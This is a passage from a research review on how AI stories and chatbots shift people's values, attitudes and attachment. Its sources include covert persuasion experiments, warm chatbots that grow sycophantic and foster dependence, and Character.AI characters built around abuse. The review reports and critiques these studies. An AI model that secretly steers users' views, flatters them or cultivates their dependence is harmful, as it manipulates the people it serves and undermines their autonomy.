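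Readers rated the personalized stories 0.58 points higher for relevance and 0.40 points higher for relatability on seven-point scales. Personalization did not reliably raise ratings of empathy with the narrator, understanding or authenticity. Adding gentle humour had no effect on any of the five ratings. More than half of all ratings were at the top of the scale, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

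Even the gain in relevance may be due only to topic. Both of the fixed stories were about eating, so a reader who wanted to walk more was comparing a story about walking with one about eating. An ordinary library of stories sorted by topic might have done as well. A story can also seem relevant without persuading the reader, and Quan and colleagues did not measure whether anyone walked more or ate better.

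In *Perfectly to a Tee*, Bhattacharjee, Zeng and colleagues (2024) asked 346 people aged 18 to 25 to pick a negative thought that often troubled them and describe the situation behind it. Each person was then randomly assigned to read either a story that human writers had produced for an earlier mental health programme or one that an LLM had adapted to their circumstances. On average, the LLM stories did better at reducing belief in the negative thought, prompting reflection and suggesting something to do about it, and readers found them about as authentic. The LLM stories worked better than untailored human ones, at least within one session, but the study can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of authorship. The LLM also had human-written stories to use as models.

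Readers were less impressed when stories were tailored more loosely. In *Argumentation-Based Person-Tailored Storytelling for Older Adults* (Baskar, Kaelin and colleagues, 2026), 55 people aged 66 to 83 chose which of five fictional characters was most like themselves, then read eight AI stories about that character's activities. Each story had a purpose, such as persuading readers to do something or helping them weigh a decision. Readers recognised the intended purpose in only 30.6 per cent of assessments and saw no clear purpose in a third. More than half said they would not use such a system. The study did not measure persuasion, so we can't infer that the stories failed to persuade.

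### AI and human storytellers

The available comparisons don't suggest that AI prose is more persuasive than human prose in general, though they used models that are now very old. If it were, personalization might have little to do with these results. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) gave 100 German students 50 minutes each to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a set subject, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023 they gave the same 100 tasks to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and randomly assigned 380 people to read one of the 200 stories. Readers of the AI stories were less absorbed, apparently because those stories used fewer personal pronouns, but they found them just as novel and entertaining as other readers found the students' stories. Because the human writers were students, the study provides little evidence about how AI compares with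 a professional scriptwriter.

*Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024) used the stronger GPT-4 and found that its stories often absorbed and persuaded readers as much as human ones did. Readers also argued back less against the AI stories. The human stories came from earlier research and real campaigns, which makes this the more useful comparison for entertainment-education. However, in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu describes AI as good at consistency and logic but "still weaker at writing engaging stories than people are".

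Readers also react to who they think wrote a story. Appel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which readers found identical stories about 0.45 SD less absorbing when the stories were labelled as AI-generated. This could limit how far an AI story companion influences its users, who generally know they are talking to an AI. But the label may matter less once people help to write the story. In the Michigan studies, people who disliked AI responded to the As-If Machine about as strongly as everyone else. Quan's study of older adults didn't test the label's effect, because the researchers presented the stories as posts by other older people.

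### Interactive and fixed stories

An interactive story might persuade people more because they make the choices themselves. In *A Day in Their Shoes* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 100 people each spent a simulated day as a janitor, firefighter, police officer or caregiver. GPT-4o described a situation and offered some options, the player chose one or typed something else, and the story continued from there. Players said they understood the job better afterwards, although some noticed that the model had repeated stereotypes about it.

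All 100 people played the game, so the before-and-after comparison cannot show whether a fixed story would have done as well, or whether answering the same questions twice changed the answers. *Interactive narratives reveal the personalizing effect of agency on episodic memory* used a better design, in which some readers chose the course of a branching story while others read it without that control. However, it tested what people remembered rather than what they came to think. A version that measured attitudes, with an LLM writing the story, would show what interaction adds.

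### Changing the values in a plot

Sabido's teams drew up a values grid before they wrote a scene, whereas an LLM can change the outlook of a finished story in seconds. In *From We to Me*, Patil, Bavikadi and colleagues (2026) turned collectivist stories, in which people succeed together and answer to the group, into individualist ones, and vice versa. In one folk tale, a spring will flow "only when all hands dig", but in the new version one determined person is enough.

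The experiments compared two methods of making a story more individualistic or more collectivistic. The simple method was to tell the LLM to do so in a single sentence. In the guided method, an LLM scored each passage on 40 questions, such as whose goals count and who gets the credit. Software then picked the passages that would shift the score most if changed, and the LLM rewrote them. With GPT-4o, the single sentence raised the individualism score of collectivist stories by 27 per cent, while the guided method raised it by 97 per cent and typically needed to change only about a third of the text. In the opposite direction, the single sentence was often nearly enough, raising the collectivism score by 75 per cent with GPT-4o and by 88 per cent with DeepSeek-R1, which did worse with the guided method.

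An LLM did the scoring, so these figures measure the text and not its effect on readers. The method is also less faithful to the original than claimed. In Hans Christian Andersen's "The Little Match Girl", the girl freezes to death alone on New Year's Eve. In the guided rewrite of that passage, the community gathers round her in "a circle of warmth and unity", and she doesn't die. Patil and colleagues measured fidelity by comparing how often each word appeared, which would not detect this change in the plot.

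A story's outlook can also change without the reader feeling that anyone has interfered. *The House with a Million Windows* (2026) describes a system that retells a person's own story in ways inspired by famous fiction. Expert users said the retellings changed what they thought their story was about, yet one called the result "very my own".

Developers can also steer a story one passage at a time, based on the reader's expected reaction. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained on human stories predicts how much suspense the next passage should create, on a scale from 0 to 100. A larger LLM writes six versions of the passage, another model estimates the suspense in each, and the software keeps the version closest to the target. This brought the rise and fall of suspense or humour 12 to 35 per cent closer to that of human-written stories. The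 method could in principle target sympathy for a character or approval of her choice. However, Li and colleagues tested only suspense and humour in their main experiments, and they mostly used an LLM in place of human readers.

### Minutes instead of months

These experiments show that an AI story about someone's own life can change what that person says soon afterwards about a policy or a troubling thought. None of them tests a serial. Sabido's serials ran for months, but the As-If Machine took six or seven minutes, the young adults in Bhattacharjee's study read one story in a session of 10 to 20 minutes, and Quan's participants read four in about half an hour.

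The nearest thing to an exception is a small randomized trial of "Reverie", an interactive AI story game for stress relief. *A Generative AI Driven Interactive Narrative Serious Game for Stress Relief* (2026) found that college students who played it reported less stress than a comparison group, with stress tracked from day to day. But the trial was short, the comparison group had no alternative activity, nobody followed up with the students afterwards, and the outcomes were stress and ways of coping with it.

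None of these experiments measured values before and after a story, and only a few measured attitudes. The largest effect on attitudes was 0.67 SD, in the satellite study. People in that study answered the attitude questions right after they finished writing, and Ashkinaze and colleagues did not repeat the questions a week later.

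## Experiments on AI conversation, values and attachment

None of the story experiments measured values, but a recent experiment on ordinary AI conversation did. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked people to advise strangers on real dilemmas, had most of them talk the problem over with an AI first, and measured everyone's values three times. (They are a different team from Rahmani and colleagues, who pooled the drama experiments.)

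### Schwartz's circle of values

The experiment relies on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which treats values as goals that people rank against each other. Almost everyone cares about both success and other people, so people differ mainly in which they put first when the two conflict. In the current version of the theory, 19 values form a circle divided into four groups. Neighbouring values, such as security and tradition, tend to go together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

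| Group | Goals it includes | Opposite group | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, excitement, pleasure | Conservation | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Openness to change | Social |
| Self-transcendence | The welfare of friends, strangers and nature | Self-enhancement | Social |

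Researchers usually measure these values with the PVQ-RR, a revised version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. It has 57 short portraits, three for each value, each describing a person who considers a particular goal important. Respondents rate each portrait from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Someone who rates every portrait 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every portrait 3, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from their scores.

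Rahman and colleagues split the questionnaire into three sets of 19 portraits so that nobody would see the same one twice. They first checked on 100 other people that each set gave nearly the same group scores as the full version. Their main measure is personal focus minus social focus, weighted by the number of portraits in each group:

(4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10.

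Suppose a woman averages 4.0 for openness, 3.0 for self-enhancement, 4.2 for conservation and 4.6 for self-transcendence. Her personal focus is 3.57 and her social focus is 4.40, so her score is −0.83. If her self-enhancement rose by one point and nothing else changed, her score would be −0.40.

### Ten minutes with a "thinking partner"

In each of three phases, the 200 participants, all adults in the United States, read a dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote that person advice and filled in one set of portraits. Every dilemma involved a conflict between personal and social goals. For example, one poster had to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city that their partner liked.

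Only the second phase involved an AI. Rahman and colleagues randomly assigned 150 people to discuss the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. Each chat lasted at least five messages or ten minutes, whichever came first. The AI had a hidden instruction to act as a thinking partner, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". The instruction didn't mention any specific values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

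In the first phase, all four groups leaned slightly towards social goals. After the conversation, the ChatGPT group's scores moved towards personal goals by 0.43 points more than the readers' scores did, compared with 0.38 for the Claude group and 0.31 for the Gemini group (0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 SD). Most of the change was in self-enhancement. Self-transcendence scores hardly changed before the adjustment for each person's average rating, so participants were rating success more highly without saying they cared much less about other people.

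The shift had almost disappeared by the end of the third phase, which took about six minutes. The AI groups now differed from the readers by between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Most of the narrowing came from the AI groups moving back, but perhaps a third came from the readers, who had been drifting slowly towards personal goals all along. With 50 people in each group, an effect half the original size could easily have gone undetected, so some of the shift may have remained.

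The cause of the shift is less clear. The AI groups spent nearly four minutes longer on the second phase than the readers did, and a live conversation, unlike the fixed text, could raise new considerations. The extra time thinking about a stranger's career might bring achievement to mind even without an AI. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models passed on the individualistic priorities of the Western societies that shaped them. This explanation fits earlier audits of what such models write, but the experiment did not test it.

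Participants' opinions of the AI were a poor predictor of who had shifted. Their ratings on seven measures, including likeability, trust and the quality of its answers, together explained 7.5 per cent of the variation in the shift. This was not statistically significant, although a sample of 150 people is too small to rule out a modest link. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar gap between perceptions and influence for a chatbot instructed to treat the user's conduct as justified. In the Michigan experiments on co-written stories, people who disliked AI responded about as strongly as everyone else.

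People's written advice would not have revealed the shift either. Each person borrowed words and ideas from her own conversation, and her advice resembled that conversation more than it resembled someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But people who had used the same AI did not give more similar advice.

Whether this was a change in values depends on how long a value has to last. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's underlying ranking of values, which normally changes over years, from the priorities that are active during a particular decision. They found a change in the active priorities, which could still matter to someone who asks an AI about a job offer and replies to the employer straight afterwards. Longer changes are possible, at least when an exercise deliberately targets values, for instance by asking people to think of reasons for holding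 one. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 such experiments that changed people's reported values by small to medium amounts, and one 30-minute exercise whose effects were still detectable four weeks later.

### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

The effect of a chat may last longer when the AI has instructions to change the user's mind. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral each was on a scale from 1 to 9.

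After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the participant had given more than 5 and for a stricter view if she had given less. In the other four rounds, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether she preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the scenario again, and 47 of them rated it a third time about two weeks later.

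| What the chatbot did | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot had argued for and stayed there. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

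These numbers are harder to interpret than they look, because the participant's first rating determined which way the chatbot argued. Someone who gives an unusually high rating, perhaps because they misread the scenario or were in a bad mood, will probably give a lower one next time, and the reverse is true of unusually low ratings. This regression to the mean would push the ratings in the first two rows of the table towards the middle even if the chatbot had no influence. It would not show up in the third row, which averages high and low first ratings together, because their movements would cancel out. Regression could also look like an effect that grows over time, since people remember their first answer after five minutes but not after two weeks. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Choosing the direction of the argument at random for every scenario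 would have been a simpler safeguard.

Despite the paper's title, a rating of one manager's behaviour is an attitude, not a value. People's ratings of the four scenarios they had not discussed barely changed. Those ratings should have fallen too if the chats had made people more lenient in general, since the chatbot argued for leniency with nearly everyone. The chats also had a weak and inconsistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer.

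Participants liked the chatbot about equally, and found it equally convincing, whether it argued about the scenario or chatted about pets. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. That doesn't follow, because people can notice that a chatbot is arguing with them and still like it.

### Two meanings of "neutral"

The neutral chats changed nothing in Hong Kong, whereas in the American experiment a neutral AI shifted people's priorities. These results are compatible because "neutral" meant different things. In Hong Kong it meant a conversation about pets, which gave participants no reason to reconsider the manager. The American AI discussed the dilemma at length and was neutral only in that it didn't recommend a course of action. It still had to choose which considerations to raise. We don't know how a balanced discussion of the manager would have affected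 the Hong Kong ratings.

The way each study measured its effect may also explain the difference in duration. After two weeks, Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts the chatbot had argued about, so participants could recall the argument or their own last answer. Rahman and colleagues asked about goals in life generally, just after a new dilemma unrelated to the earlier conversation. People may still find an argument about nepotism convincing long after they have stopped thinking much about career goals. The obvious next experiment is to give participants the PVQ-RR two weeks after a persuasive conversation.

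### Political persuasion

Much larger experiments on politics confirm that an AI's arguments can have a lasting effect, although most of it fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults who had discussed a political issue with GPT-4o kept between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate change a month later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, questioned people again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 but was still detectable. The effect of human persuaders, some of them champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The AI had also persuaded people to give more to charity at the time, but had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. As with the dramas, attitudes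 and behaviour don't always change to the same degree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the versions of an AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most.

In all these experiments, participants had a conversation designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion hidden in everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, this had changed attitudes by 0.034 SD. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which changed attitudes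 by 0.36 SD.

Part of the tenfold gap arose because four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even those the chatbot did try to persuade moved by only 0.068 SD. Timing probably explains some of the rest, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded at the rate found for GPT-4o, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, still twice the 0.068 SD from hidden persuasion.

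People exposed to the hidden attempt were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. This is fairly reassuring about assistants that people use for work and errands, but less so about storytelling, because an AI that writes the plot can bring up a subject itself.

### A month of daily conversations

Participants in these experiments had no particular relationship with the AI, but Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the relationship itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

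They did this by changing the model's internal calculations. An LLM converts the text it processes into long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues used thousands of paired examples to find a pattern in those numbers that distinguishes replies that seek a relationship with the user from replies that avoid one. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, and it joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while subtracting the pattern made it formal and impersonal. The researchers could vary the strength continuously and used five settings from −1 to +1.

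A written instruction is simpler than adjusting the model, but users can override it during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through, models following written instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the adjusted model changed by less than a quarter of a point. Warmer settings also made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear, so some of the effects of "warmth" may be effects of agreement. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which is far smaller than today's leading systems.

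In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A second trial gave 1,506 people a single session and a follow-up survey about a month later. Within each trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the AI's warmth setting, the subject (personal problems or government policy) and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. They did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparing a month of conversations with a single session is less reliable than comparing groups within a trial.

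### Liking and attachment

At the first session, people found the warm, relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was about 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by about 3 points over the month as people tired of them, and ratings of the cold ones rose by slightly more as people got used to them. A moderately warm setting was the most popular, and the warmest put some people off. Warmth made no difference to how helpful people found the AI.

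Attachment, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking models. It rose in every group, by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with the warm models. However, most of the rise came in the last week, so it may reflect the approaching end of the trial as well as a growing bond. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the AI, and this decline was also faster with the warm models.

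Kirk and colleagues treat rising sadness combined with falling enjoyment as a possible early sign of dependence. They found this pattern in 23 per cent of participants, but they counted even the slightest rise or fall. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show the pattern. When they compared warm models discussing personal problems with cold models discussing policy, the estimate was one more for every 11. People who had used the warm models also said they were about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

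A month of warm conversation brought no measurable benefit to mental health or social life. People who discussed their personal problems ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy. Their mood improved more right after talking to a warm model than to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month.

Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so it can't show how AI conversation compares with other daily habits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a three-week randomized trial that makes this comparison. Some of its 183 participants chatted with an AI companion every day, and the others played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chats.

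Attachment also depends on the user's initial trust and earlier experience with AI companions. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarizes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent on it. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already used AI companions talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week. From the third week, their view of it began to resemble their view of their own companion. The study had no comparison group, but the result suggests that people may carry expectations from one companion to the next.

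### What memory changed

People might grow more attached to an AI that remembers them. In half of the month-long trial, software summarized each conversation and gave the summaries to the AI before the next one. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember their earlier conversations, participants gave an average rating of 84 out of 100 with the summaries and 33 without them.

The AI's memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found it, or on their wellbeing. It did make people see the AI as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by 3 points, and as slightly more conscious, by 4.5 points. Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth creates an illusion of being known. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking model rated how well it remembered them 13 points higher than the others did.

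An AI's memory may affect what people do with it more than how much they like it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked an AI for advice every day for five days. Those whose AI used either their earlier conversations or their survey answers sought advice and shared information differently from the rest.

### Beliefs about AI

The month of conversation also affected people's beliefs about AI in general. At the end, Kirk and colleagues asked whether AI assistants are really conscious, have emotions, know that they exist, and feel pain or pleasure. Most people still thought AI is not truly conscious. But on a 100-point scale combining the answers, users of relationship-seeking models scored 4.93 points higher than users of relationship-avoiding ones. In the single-session trial, the difference was 0.88 points and not statistically significant.

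Kirk and colleagues conclude that changing such beliefs takes repeated conversations. That is plausible, but the two trials also differed in timing. The daily users answered on the last day of their conversations, whereas the single-session group answered after a month without the AI, when a small effect could have faded. Nobody answered these questions at the start, so the 4.93-point difference could come from warm models raising belief in AI consciousness, cold models lowering it, or both.

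These are beliefs about AI, and the published results include no measure of general values. Participants also had a weekly conversation with the AI about a moral dilemma, and another about giving part of a bonus to charity, but Kirk and colleagues left those results for a separate paper.

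## What people do with AI story companions

Users of AI story companions choose their own characters and plots and can continue for as long as they like, whereas researchers chose the task and the length of each session in the experiments described so far. Most of what we know about users' choices comes from surveys, published character descriptions, donated chats and interviews.

### How many people use them, and for how long

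Before their month-long trial began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed the 2,028 British adults who had signed up. Over the previous year, 33 per cent had sought company, social contact or emotional support from an AI. Eight per cent did so every week and 4 per cent every day. Most turned to a general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent used one designed for companionship. The sample was representative of the census, but people who agree to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may be keener on AI than other adults.

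*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey that asked 2,002 adults directly about AI companions, for example on Replika or Character.AI. Twenty per cent had tried one. Nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice, while 44 per cent, or about 9 per cent of the whole sample, used one at least weekly. This sample also leans towards AI users, as 93 per cent had used an LLM, compared with 58 per cent in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. If LLM users nationally try companions at the same rate, the share of all adults who have tried one is nearer 13 per cent.

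Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between 5 and 20 per cent. Someone who plays out a fantasy adventure on Character.AI has used a companion product, but could truthfully say she has never used AI for companionship. Figures for teenagers have a similar problem. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72 per cent had tried AI companions and 52 per cent used them regularly. A third used them for social purposes, but that category combines role-play with friendship, romance, emotional support and conversation practice.

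Regular users spend far more time with AI than the participants in any of the experiments did. In *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), 467 American and British adults who used AI socially reported an average of 5.5 hours a week. Answers varied so much (SD 7.5 hours) that a minority must account for much of the total. Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, and the company's own figures for average daily use range from 75 minutes to about two hours (Blake, Carter and Velloso, *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, 2026). At 75 minutes a day, a user would take less than seven weeks to match the 120 half-hour episodes that Sabido thought an audience needed before lasting changes could begin. However, the user may divide that time among dozens of characters, while Sabido's audience followed one cast.

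### Story or support?

People who use AI companions for stories often seem to get support from them too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 12 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51 per cent described their relationship with a character in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

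In the same study, 237 users donated 4,664 chat sessions, which averaged about 100 messages each. Emotional or social support came up in 80 per cent of the sessions, romantic role-play in 68 per cent, and "risky and dark" role-play about illicit or taboo subjects in 31 per cent. Even among donors who came mainly for entertainment, about four in five had at least one chat involving emotional support, and nearly as many had one involving romance.

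Software sorted these chats, and it probably couldn't always tell the two purposes apart. If a user's character weeps on the shoulder of Marta, the fictional midwife, the user may be upset or just writing a scene. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companion-like talk can be part of the plot. The people who shared their chats may also be unrepresentative, since they were only about a fifth of those surveyed.

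Why people use AI companions seems to matter for their well-being. People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than others, whereas heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being. But everyone answered the survey only once, and people with few friends were more likely to seek companionship, so the low well-being may have come before the chats.

A user's purpose can also change. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), Lee, Bo and colleagues interviewed 13 people in close relationships with AI, nearly all with general-purpose chatbots. None had set out to find a romantic partner, and four had begun with creative work such as writing or role-play. Some said the AI later suggested role-plays, or built imaginary worlds that the two of them kept returning to. Other users continue to treat the AI as a colleague. One of the 20 users Eom and Renner (2026)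 interviewed for *Interpersonalized Affordances* compared it to a "mini writers' room of two".

### The characters people choose

Researchers could count how many heroines in Brazil's novelas had no children. The closest equivalent for AI stories is *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,468 character descriptions on Character.AI.

The researchers began with a list of characters published by the site, then collected the other public characters from each creator's page. Between April and August 2025 they gathered 5.76 million descriptions, from which they drew two samples in English. The popular sample combined the 1,000 characters with the most messages and the 1,000 with the most likes, for a total of 1,468 after duplicates were removed. The random sample contained 1,000 characters. A typical popular character had exchanged about 29 million messages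 with users, compared with about 800 for a typical random one. The random sample therefore represents the characters users write, and the popular sample those they spend their time on.

The researchers classified the relationships themselves, and used an LLM to pick out plain facts such as a character's age or gender.

| What the description contains | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
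| Romance with the user, or a hint of it | 63% | 51% |
| A clearly non-romantic relationship | 5% | 6% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| A school setting | 20% | 14% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |
| A character from existing fiction or another fandom | 39% | 57% |

Most of the characters are male. Of the popular descriptions that gave a gender, 87 per cent included at least one male character and 17 per cent at least one woman. The male character is often a boss, a celebrity or a school bully, and the user is his assistant, his fan or his target. Users had exchanged 134 million messages with one character called "Mafia Boss Fling".

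The characters' ages are less clear, because only 23 per cent of popular descriptions gave one. Of those, 21 per cent included a character aged 13 to 17, which is about 5 per cent of the sample. These figures, from Kieserman and colleagues, contradict their statement that an "overwhelming majority" of the characters were explicitly coded as under age. The many school settings suggest that the real share of under-age characters is higher, though still far from a majority.

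The violence category includes characters who are violent by profession as well as those who hurt the user. In some descriptions, the violence is an obstacle on the way to love. In one, an abusive man hates the user, but she has found a way to make him fall in love with her. Sabido would have made this man a negative character and shown how he suffered for his behaviour, whereas here the woman is led to expect a reward for staying.

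The description is only a premise, however. Viewers of a novela all saw the same finished story, in which the heroine had no children, whereas a user can leave the man, have him arrested or turn the story into a comedy. The study did not include any chats, so we don't know how often users did so.

The direction of influence is also harder to work out than it was in Brazil. Globo's writers gave their characters small families for their own reasons, while most viewers had large ones. On Character.AI, users write the characters and decide which become popular, so the count partly measures tastes they already had. Romantic fiction was full of captors and crime bosses long before LLMs. The researchers collected the descriptions a few months before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s, so the mix of characters may have changed since.

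### What the model adds to the story

Users complain that chats can stray far from their descriptions. One person on Reddit complimented a character once and immediately received a marriage proposal. Teenagers told each other about sibling and foster-father characters who kept turning romantic, and about villains who "suddenly have morals" and refuse to murder anyone. Complaints can't show how common such turns are, but they suggest that the model's own tendencies affect a story, whatever the user has written.

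Studies of AI fiction have had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten LLMs with stories people posted in a Reddit writing forum. The LLMs' stories resembled one another more than the human stories did. Telling the models what to avoid, or increasing the randomness in their choice of words, made little difference. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), popular Chinese models repeatedly used one plot, in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

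Some of this sameness comes from training. Once an LLM can continue text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of one open model, OLMo 32B, from before, during and after this further training. They had each version continue 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker* and 330 by non-professional writers, cut off at various points.

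Human authors tend to dwell on a subject for several sentences and then jump to another. In the model's continuations of the *New Yorker* stories, these jumps were less uneven than in the human originals, by 8 per cent with the earliest version of the model, 15 per cent after the first stage of further training, and 22 per cent by the end. The model also came to write more neutral sentences and fewer that conveyed conflict, surprise or curiosity. The stylistic differences between the three collections shrank by more than 90 per cent, so the fully trained model continued a literary story and an amateur one in much the same voice.

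The researchers had to change how they prompted the model between the earliest version and the next, so the first drop is not purely an effect of training. The later drop does not have this problem. OLMo is a research model, and a companion product might produce more variety, since it has a character to play and a user who answers back. But if the pattern carries over to role-play, millions of private stories could lean the same way without anyone planning it, much as Globo's novelas did. Li and colleagues measured subject, emotion and style. To find out which way the stories lean, someone would have to count what happens in them, such as how often the violent lover gets what he wants.

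### Role-play as play

Teenagers' own accounts often sound more like make-believe than romance. Blake and colleagues studied 4,172 self-introductions on Character.AI's official server on the chat platform Discord, along with 148 posts by under-18s. Half of the people who introduced themselves gave an age between 13 and 17, and a third gave no age. Of the under-18s, 59 per cent had created at least one character.

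Many users had a single "character" play a whole cast. A 14-year-old who loved theatre made an unruly troupe of travelling actors, and another user had three soldiers from the game *Call of Duty* open a bakery. One teenager's plot grew to the length of three books. Users' favourite characters changed with what they were watching or playing. One user's favourite came from an animated series in November and from a different franchise in February. If that is typical, users have less time to form the kind of bond with any one character that a listener might form with Bahia, the midwife in the Sudanese drama.

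Some of the play was dark. Users enjoyed pretending to be kidnapped or to go on killing sprees, and some made "angst" characters to have a good cry. A 14-year-old created "fake friends", a trio who leave the user out. Blake and colleagues interpret much of this as ordinary boundary-testing, like tormenting the characters in *The Sims*, but don't suggest that all of it is harmless. An older user said "it meant nothing" when they made up torture stories as a child.

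That may well be true, but users may not be good judges of it. In the American experiment on advice, people's opinions of the AI poorly predicted whose priorities had shifted. The Discord server also attracts enthusiasts, and teenagers who regretted their role-play would have had little reason to introduce themselves there. Some people on Reddit did describe regret. Kieserman and colleagues quote users who skipped classes to chat or lost interest in everything else, although others were grateful for the escape.

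### Changes people report in their own lives

One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees attributed leaving a religion to an AI companion's influence. None of the experiments found anything comparable. Leaving a religion might be a change in values in the full sense, because tradition is one of the values in Schwartz's circle and leaving could affect many parts of a person's life.

The account cannot prove that the companion caused the change. If one adult in 100 leaves a religion each year, 200,000 of 20 million users would do so even without any influence from the AI, and many of them would probably have talked it over with the AI first. Someone may also turn to an AI because she already has doubts that she can't voice at home. And the researchers recruited largely through online communities devoted to AI relationships, where people who consider their companion important are easier to find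 than people who tried one and were indifferent.

Reports about love and marriage are more detailed. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had had a romantic relationship with an AI. The interviews took place in the spring and summer of 2026. Twelve participants also picked out key moments from their old chats, so the researchers did not have to rely only on memory. Several said that they now expected a human partner to listen and comfort them. One man had come to want a partner who was "a little more obedient". Four wondered whether or believed that they might one day share a reality with their companion outside the computer, in this life or after death.

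One woman's companion played a professor, and she had acted out a pregnancy with him, including check-ups and shopping for baby clothes. She said she could now probably accept a marriage arranged by her family, even without love, as long as it did not harm her, because she had already experienced an ideal relationship. A scriptwriter would be unlikely to plan that lesson. She may just as well have been resigned to such a marriage already and found in the story a way to live with it.

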